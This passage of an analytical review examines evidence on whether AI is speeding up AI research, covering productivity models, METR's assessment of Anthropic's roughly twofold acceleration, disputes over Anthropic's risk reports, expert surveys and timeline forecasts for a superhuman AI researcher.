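Setting M to 8 and β to a half gives the following results.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The researcher speed-up barely changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, and they spend the time they save on other work. When code is a good substitute, a smaller increase in coding speed is enough, because researchers move most of their time into coding. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the speed-up is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor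 by which code output increases. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, so the effects nearly cancel partly by luck, because the real figure was 8.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at one half while admitting considerable uncertainty. In the simplest version, the speed-up is exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers used to divide their time.

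The biggest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa tried a version in which AI helps less with important code, so that if people wrote routine code eight times faster, they would write important code only twice as fast. The researcher speed-up then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Programmers in METR's first trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines with AI, according to a rough central estimate. If the same were true at Anthropic, the speed-up in Kwa's version would be about 1.8 to 2.1.

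Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, though the newer models don't seem much wordier than the earlier ones. But researchers may also write barely useful code, or code more than they should because it has become fun. His central estimate is about 2.5.

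Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who co-led the first trial, also finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measurement. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives a researcher speed-up of about 1.6 times. Rush also questions which employees the code output figure covers, since people outside research may contribute code too.

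The increase in the amount of code is evidence against a low elasticity only if researchers stop coding when more code is no longer worth their time. Kwa treats the eightfold increase as evidence against strong bottlenecks because, at an elasticity of zero, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, so in his model the amount of code could at most double. But if researchers keep coding because it takes so little effort, most of the extra code could be useless, and other work could still be the bottleneck.

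Kwa's estimate may be too low because it assumes that AI helps researchers only with code. If AI also made the rest of their work 1.3 times faster, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, AI seems likely to make researchers about 2 times faster by mid-2026, but the evidence doesn't rule out 1.5 or 3 times.

### From researchers to AI progress

Research also depends on compute, which doesn't increase just because researchers get more done. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers get 2.5 times as much done with the same compute, the company's research goes only about 1.7 times faster. To double the pace, they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done. If labour's exponent were a third, close to the share of costs that Cunningham and colleagues used, the 2.5-fold gain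 would make research only 1.4 times faster.

This fits what Anthropic has said about its own pace. In April 2026 it described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling, as quoted by Kwa. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would have more than doubled the pace, which is another sign that their estimates were too high.

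Extra output can also pile up before it helps improve a new model. Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. If a lab has only enough chips to test ten ideas a month, researchers who produce 40 instead of 20 speed up progress only by letting the lab choose a better ten to test.

Anthropic argues that faster execution matters even if Claude never learns to choose good research questions. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare brilliant ideas. That is a good reason to expect partial automation to help, since agents are good at fixing what breaks. But seeing what breaks at a large scale requires a large training run, so this kind of progress may also be among the most dependent on compute.

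Even a modest contribution from AI could matter before full automation. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. Kwa makes a related point about Anthropic's threshold for concern, which is AI doubling the company's pace. If the company's compute grew eightfold over two years while its researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be about 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached a factor of two.

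## Observation: whether AI progress itself has sped up

A more direct test of whether AI is speeding up AI progress is to check whether new models are improving faster than they used to, which avoids guessing how much an engineer's extra code is worth. METR tried this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. The cause of the speedup, and whether it will last, are much harder to determine.

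### From benchmark scores to a pace

A single benchmark is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. Scores usually start near zero, climb quickly and level off near 100%, so steady progress can look like a burst followed by a stall. A capability index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty to avoid this. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A standard way to build such an index is to assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

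expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability *C* equals a test's difficulty *D* scores 50%, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose a is 1 for every benchmark. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A year later, a second model scores 95% on it and 50% on a hard benchmark. Six months later, a third model scores 95% on the hard one. Each step from 50% to 95% is worth 2.9 units of ability, so the pace has doubled, from 2.9 units a year to 5.9. The easy benchmark alone would have shown almost no progress in the last six months, because the second model already scored 95% on it.

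The doubling in pace depends on how much the hard benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they were all about equally difficult, scores would rise more steeply with ability. With an a of 2, the last step would be only 1.5 units, and the pace would not have changed.

Mixing internal and public release dates can also distort estimates of the pace of progress. Suppose staff could use one model in January, the public got it in March, and staff could use the next model in July. The real gap is six months, but counting from the first model's public date to the second's internal date gives four, which overestimates the pace by half. More frequent releases can look like faster progress too. Epoch AI therefore prepares its data in four ways when it tests for acceleration. One of them draws straight lines between record-setting models to remove this effect.

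### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a time commitment equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

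In the main estimate, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of calculating this give different results.

| Estimate of the new pace, relative to the old | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis, which adds newer unreleased models |
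| 1.4 | The same index with models from all developers |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's range across alternative analysis choices |
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising | The judgement of most of METR's team, using all the evidence |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the tasks. Changing the assumed difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data therefore favour an acceleration, but it could be very small. METR's broader judgement, which not everyone on the team shared, also draws on evidence from inside the company.

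Bot Mutiny reports that METR has two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its models have improved less than they appear to have. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores make the earlier trend look too steep and 1.4 is an underestimate. METR had this kind of access only at Anthropic, so the comparison probably also leaves out the best models that other companies were using internally.

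The choice of comparison period may also exaggerate the speed-up. If Anthropic's normal pace was 12 index points a year but it averaged only 10 a year between March 2024 and October 2025, a new pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the recorded pace but only 1.6 times the normal one. METR accepts that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German.

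All of these estimates concern well-specified tasks, whose answers can be graded by computer or against a marking guide. AI tends to improve fastest at such tasks, so the index may exaggerate how much faster models are improving at work with vague goals. METR also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. A twofold gain on AECI is therefore only weak evidence about research judgement, which was hard to score in the tests described earlier.

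### One jump or a lasting change

The first sign of an acceleration at Anthropic was Claude Mythos Preview. When it appeared in spring 2026, the company seemed to have made about six months of normal progress in two months. Anthropic credited the jump to human research, not to help from AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treated Mythos as one data point that extra compute might explain.

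That was a sensible reading at the time, because you can't tell from one model whether the pace has changed for good. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, then jumps by six points with one model and goes back to one point a month. Two months after the jump, the average pace since then, counting the jump, is four times the old one. After a year it is 1.5 times, and after two years 1.25 times. If the pace had changed for good, the average would stay high.

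METR could test this because it had scores for later models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. thezvi argues that these unreleased models rule out describing Mythos as a one-off step in an otherwise unchanged trend, which the released models alone would still allow. Adding them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The evidence covers only a few models over a few months, but it makes a lasting change a more likely explanation than a single lucky model.

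Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos jump is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose a researcher has 30 ideas and one of them works. Without AI, the researcher has time to test only 10, so has a one-in-three chance of finding the good one. With AI writing the code, the researcher can test all 30 and is sure to find it. A list of who contributed what would credit the researcher, because the idea is entirely human, even though AI tripled the chance of finding it.

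### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute quadrupled every year both before and after the acceleration began, it would have contributed to progress in both periods without making the second faster. METR's conclusion doesn't rule out other causes, such as more staff or more chips for experiments.

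METR's staff guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. They based this subjective judgement partly on interviews and surveys in which Anthropic staff described large gains from using AI, and partly on internal data that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

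If the 80% figure is right, AI is less than doubling the pace of progress. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI is multiplying it by about 1.7.

Even this is more than expected from the productivity evidence. Kwa estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive by mid-2026, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. But research supplies only part of AI progress. If half of the earlier progress came from growth in training compute, and that growth did not speed up, research at 1.7 times its old speed would make overall progress only 1.35 times as fast. AI may have helped researchers more by October than in summer, or METR's estimate of AI's contribution may be too high. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because improvements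 get harder to find and progress depends so much on compute.

The staff polls suggest a much larger effect, but they are very loose evidence. Employees voted by adding emoji to a Slack message. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold gain would make research 3.9 times as fast with the same compute. METR discounted the polls both because of the gap between individual and company-wide gains and because people put little effort into their answers. If people exaggerated by about the same amount both times, the increase from six to twelve may be more informative than either number.

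Staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR's estimates of the pace and its cause are roughly right, partial automation has already sped up progress substantially, with people still directing the work and filling the gaps in AI's abilities.

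### Whether the pace is still rising

A pace of 1.9 is an average over about a year. The actual pace could, for example, have jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, or climbed from 1.5 to 2.3.

METR's view of the causes better fits the second history, in which the pace kept climbing. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 but now supply only about 20% of the extra pace. If the pace has been 1.9 times the old one throughout, and other causes supplied two-thirds of the extra 0.9 at first, their contribution would have had to fall from 0.6 to 0.18 while AI's rose by exactly the same amount. If the pace instead climbed from 1.5 to 2.3, other causes could have contributed a steady 0.26, which is about half of the extra pace at the start and 20% at the end, and AI would account for all of the increase. This is only weak evidence that the pace is still rising,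 because the 80% share for AI is a guess. But METR also says its estimate may be too low, in part because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. The feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe may be too weak to sustain acceleration, in which case a lab could double its pace and then stay at that pace even without a bottleneck.

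### What outsiders can check

Other researchers can at least compare METR's index with the scores of released models to check the acceleration, but they have to rely more on METR's word for its explanation. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need this material to judge what caused the acceleration and how long it might last.

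Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies go faster, worsening the risks. The concern is real, because if the company has found a cheap way to speed up research, an honest explanation of the measurement might reveal it. But the redactions also prevent the public from checking the claims that matter most for forecasting.

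METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR reached no conclusion about that split, so the assessment doesn't show whether safety research has sped up along with everything else. METR still had far more access than outsiders usually get, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it could not use Anthropic's internal systems freely.

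### Signals from outside Anthropic

Progress had already sped up once before AI was much help to researchers. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It previously estimated that leading models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR updated its task set in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold before 2024.

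The post expected the pace to fall again in 2026 or 2027 because companies had achieved it by expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks and rewards the successful ones. When reinforcement learning took up only 1% of training compute, a company could expand it tenfold without buying many more chips, but this is impossible once it takes up half. A new training method can therefore speed up progress for a year or two without any help from AI, which is one reason to be careful about attributing Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

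Time horizons also become unreliable when models can do nearly all the tasks in the test. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model does nearly all of them, its time horizon could be 20 hours or 200. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact. AECI has a milder form of this problem, since scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum.

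Unlike a benchmark score, revenue has no maximum, and it measures usefulness to customers. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. But the industry's total revenue can accelerate even if no company's does. Suppose one company earns 1 and grows tenfold a year, while a larger one earns 9 and grows threefold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year, as it had earlier, once it earned most of the industry's revenue. Revenue can also rise because a company finds new customers for the models it already has.

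METR has also looked for acceleration in public records, where outsiders can check every entry. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR *Notes*, April 2026) examines a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and sorts contributions by whether they came from people or AI agents. Because the standard is fixed, progress can be measured without inventing a scale for ability. But easy improvements run out, so if the record time falls by 20% a year both before and after agents join, the agents may have contributed nothing, or they may have offset the growing difficulty. Sorting the contributions helps distinguish these cases, although people who enter under their own names may also have used AI.

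In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* used public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to look for a change in the rate since language models arrived. People want these discoveries for their own sake, unlike benchmark scores. But the count also rises when more people search, and a hundred minor results may matter less than one major one. Such counts could be evidence that AI is speeding up research in general, but they would leave out a lab's best training methods, which are usually secret.

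METR's November assessment includes other developers' benchmark scores, but METR had no inside access to those companies for it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but this claim about a future system doesn't measure the current pace of progress. The best evidence of a broader acceleration is therefore METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers.

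### The dispute over Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the evidence was not public, including tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff.

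METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. The most relevant objection, mentioned earlier, is that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. A model that can't replace a researcher could still make a company's research much faster.

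Events since then have supported that objection. By October, Anthropic's pace had probably about doubled, and AI still could not make the most important contributions to training on its own. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

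The disagreement in August was over a small difference in a very uncertain number. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

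Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether it has depends partly on whether the threshold applies to the company's total pace of progress or only to the part of the speedup that AI causes. METR's central estimate for the total pace is right at a doubling. For the part that AI causes, METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.7, though a factor of 2 is well within the uncertainty. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable.

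A company will get little warning from a threshold of this kind if it waits for firm evidence of having crossed it. The lower end of METR's interval is about 79% of its central estimate, so if later measurements are equally uncertain, the whole interval will lie above 2 only when the central estimate reaches about 2.5.

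## Expert judgement: interviews, surveys and forecasts

Nobody has run a fully automated AI lab, and no controlled test shows how well AI would set a research agenda, so the best available evidence on such questions is often what informed people expect. The experts agree more about what would slow AI research down than about how fast it would go.

### A lab with 900 times the labour

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the employee but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, but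 stressed that they were very unsure.

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help if compute stayed the same. One thought many people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, which would make better selection very useful.

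If speed grows as a power of labour, a 2-fold gain from 900 times the labour implies an exponent of 0.10, and a 20-fold gain implies 0.44. Greenblatt's formula for research speed uses 0.55, which would give a 42-fold gain. The results differ partly because AI progress also depends on training compute, which the scenario didn't speed up.

The scenario also leaves out uneven abilities, because the copies are as good at everything as the people they replace. One interviewee objected that real AI would be much better than people at some things and worse at others. Because the scenario starts from full automation, the estimates don't show how much of the speed-up would come before it.

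In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. The participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress here means growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

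The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Both groups still thought a tripling was unlikely, and their original disagreement was apparently mostly about whether AI would become that capable.

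Participants' forecasts changed little when they assumed that AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. The experts put the chance of a tripling above 50% only when they assumed that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers.

The medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants, some of whom seem to have read the question differently from others. The question is also still open. The two-year period would have to begin by January 2027, and the doubling that METR later found at Anthropic would not be enough.

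### Where researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI becomes excellent at coding and then gradually takes over research. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought generating ideas would be easy and telling good ones from bad would be the hard part.

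Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought that AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at these companies, and the companies gain when investors are excited. Academics have the opposite incentive, because their colleagues may think they are cranks if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. The interviews can't show how much of the divide comes from better information and how much from who works where.

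At the 2025 workshop, participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and the faster pace soon removes each remaining bottleneck.
- **Fizzle:** Automation spreads in the same way, but the research yields too little to keep progress accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some kinds of work and not others, so people continue to set the pace.
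- **Expanding pie:** As AI takes over tasks, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

An explosion and a fizzle differ mainly in *r*, the returns to research effort. The expanding pie, in which new work for people appears as AI takes over old work, is harder to put into the earlier formulas because they assume a fixed list of tasks. Suppose people do 20% of the work and a new model takes over half of that. If people then have new work to do, such as checking what thousands of agents have done, and it takes as long as the work they gave up, research goes no faster than before.

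In all four pictures, AI does a growing share of today's tasks, so measuring that share can't show which picture is right. Toner and colleagues suggest also tracking whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work. If they don't, the expanding pie picture becomes less plausible.

### Rehearsing with better AI

Kwa (March 2026) described a two-hour game in which three METR staff acted out two working days with much better AI. The imagined AI could complete half of well-defined tasks that take a person 200 hours, while real models at the time could complete half of those that take about 12 hours. METR expected such systems in 12 to 18 months. The players, a manager and two researchers, kept their real priorities and wrote down what they and their agents did each hour. Kwa decided how well the agents did at work that was harder to check.

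Most participants thought they had got 3 to 5 times as much done as they would have with the AI of February 2026. Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic. If AI that can handle tasks 17 times as long makes people three times as fast, each doubling of task length multiplies their speed by only about 1.3.

Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time choosing between projects, keeping track of them and understanding the results. On the second day, one researcher was kept busy just working out what his colleagues' agents had built. Running experiments, collecting data from people, and getting feedback from managers and outsiders still took as long as before. Kwa sketches a future project that lasts about 42 days but includes only about eight hours of agent work. An AI company's review of the findings takes 14 of those days.

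Tom Cunningham, who took part, thought that agents could shorten some of these delays by predicting the responses researchers wait for. A draft could come with the agent's guess at a manager's comments or a survey's results, and the researcher could revise it before asking anyone. How much time this saves depends on how accurate the guesses are.

The list of delays is more useful than the estimate of 3 to 5. METR studies AI models rather than building them, so it depends more on outside reviewers and less on huge training runs than an AI company does. Kwa wanted to run another version about AI research itself.

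### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's model includes two milestones on the way to superintelligence. The first is an automated coder, which is AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which is AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This second milestone is harder to reach than full automation.

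Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Let U be how many times faster AI makes software engineers today, and U* the speed-up that an automated coder would bring. If U − 1 doubles every d months,

months remaining = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. On these guesses, reaching the final speed-up would take 21 months, until May 2028. With the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would take 15 months. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026 but his other guesses held, it would take 33 months.

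The full model adds growth in compute, improvements in research judgement and the effect of AI on its own progress. The forecasters then adjust the result using their judgement. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

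### The move to 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

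The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was making the company progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group then estimated new dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
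| Extend staff's estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gains per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data about one company. Most also extrapolate from a short recent trend, and the first depends on AI's research judgement improving steadily until it surpasses people's. Tests give conflicting results about how good that judgement is even now.

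The last method has a different weakness, which is that it treats the 1.7 as exact. Suppose METR would report a figure this high half the time when the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and 10% of the time when it was lower. Kokotajlo's August model gave a 4% chance of a true speed-up of at least 1.7, so someone who fully trusted it should have raised that chance to only about one in six after seeing METR's figure. Trusting the model less is reasonable, but then its date of February 2027 also deserves less trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

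METR would also not have been surprised if Anthropic's total pace had been only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have multiplied the pace by about 1.2, which would give much less reason to change a forecast.

Small changes to a model of this kind can move the date by years. In February 2026, METR published a version by Kwa that has only eight parameters and puts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, moved his forecast earlier after METR's assessment, but still thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not.

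### The sceptics' case

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, explained why he didn't expect *AI 2027* to come true. He argued that steep rises in benchmark scores mislead people, because companies treat a new benchmark as a target and pay for training data that closely resembles it. The higher scores then reflect improvement at what developers chose to work on, which is weaker evidence of a general increase in intelligence.

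Lambert's main argument is based on how researchers work. They look through data, build up intuitions and sometimes start a large training run on a hunch. AI is good at improving a narrow score through repeated trial and error, which can make a model somewhat better but probably wouldn't have led anyone to train GPT-3. When Lambert's team built the model Tülu 3, a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find rather than something a search could have targeted.

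His other concern is compute. He doubted that companies would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers when their human staff were already short of chips. He also proposed a test of whether research feeds back strongly into progress. If it does, companies should put more of their compute into research and make serving customers a lower priority.

A reader who thinks an explosion likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. It assumes that perfect coding AI would speed up research only about fivefold, and that people would then need about five years to build a superhuman researcher without AI's help. The reader expected a speedup of only about threefold. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of these numbers, although Lambert also doubts that AI can learn the messier parts of research at all.

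Lambert has been partly right so far. He expected people and AI to do research together for a few years, which matches what METR found at Anthropic. He also predicted no obvious acceleration, but there probably has been one on well-specified tasks.

Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, drew the diagrams that Toner and colleagues adapted to illustrate Amdahl's law and the expanding pie. The evaluation results are consistent with both ideas, since the agents handled the engineering but not the open-ended decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace researchers, but not to doubt that it can speed up their work. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case against a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 than against AI greatly speeding up research before such a system exists.

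### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI's effects. In METR's first productivity trial, economists and machine learning experts expected AI to save programmers a lot of time, but it slowed them down. A year later, most forecasts of AI's effect on the leading companies seem to have been too low.

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by early April AI tools were making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Like Cotra, he thought that speeding up staff speeds up overall progress much less, partly because better algorithms supply only perhaps 60% to 80% of that progress. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's figures for October imply about 1.7 times, a gain two to five times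 as large as he expected.

The comparison is slightly unfair to him because METR studied Anthropic, which he thought was getting more out of AI than its rivals. For all developers, METR estimated a total pace of 1.4 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase too, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, the top of his range. The 80% is METR's guess, so this partly checks one expert judgement against another.

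How accurate *AI 2027* has been depends on which measures are counted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI's boost to productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's figure.

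By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. If both estimates are right, AI's effect on research went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in less than a year. Errors in either estimate could explain some of such a large change.

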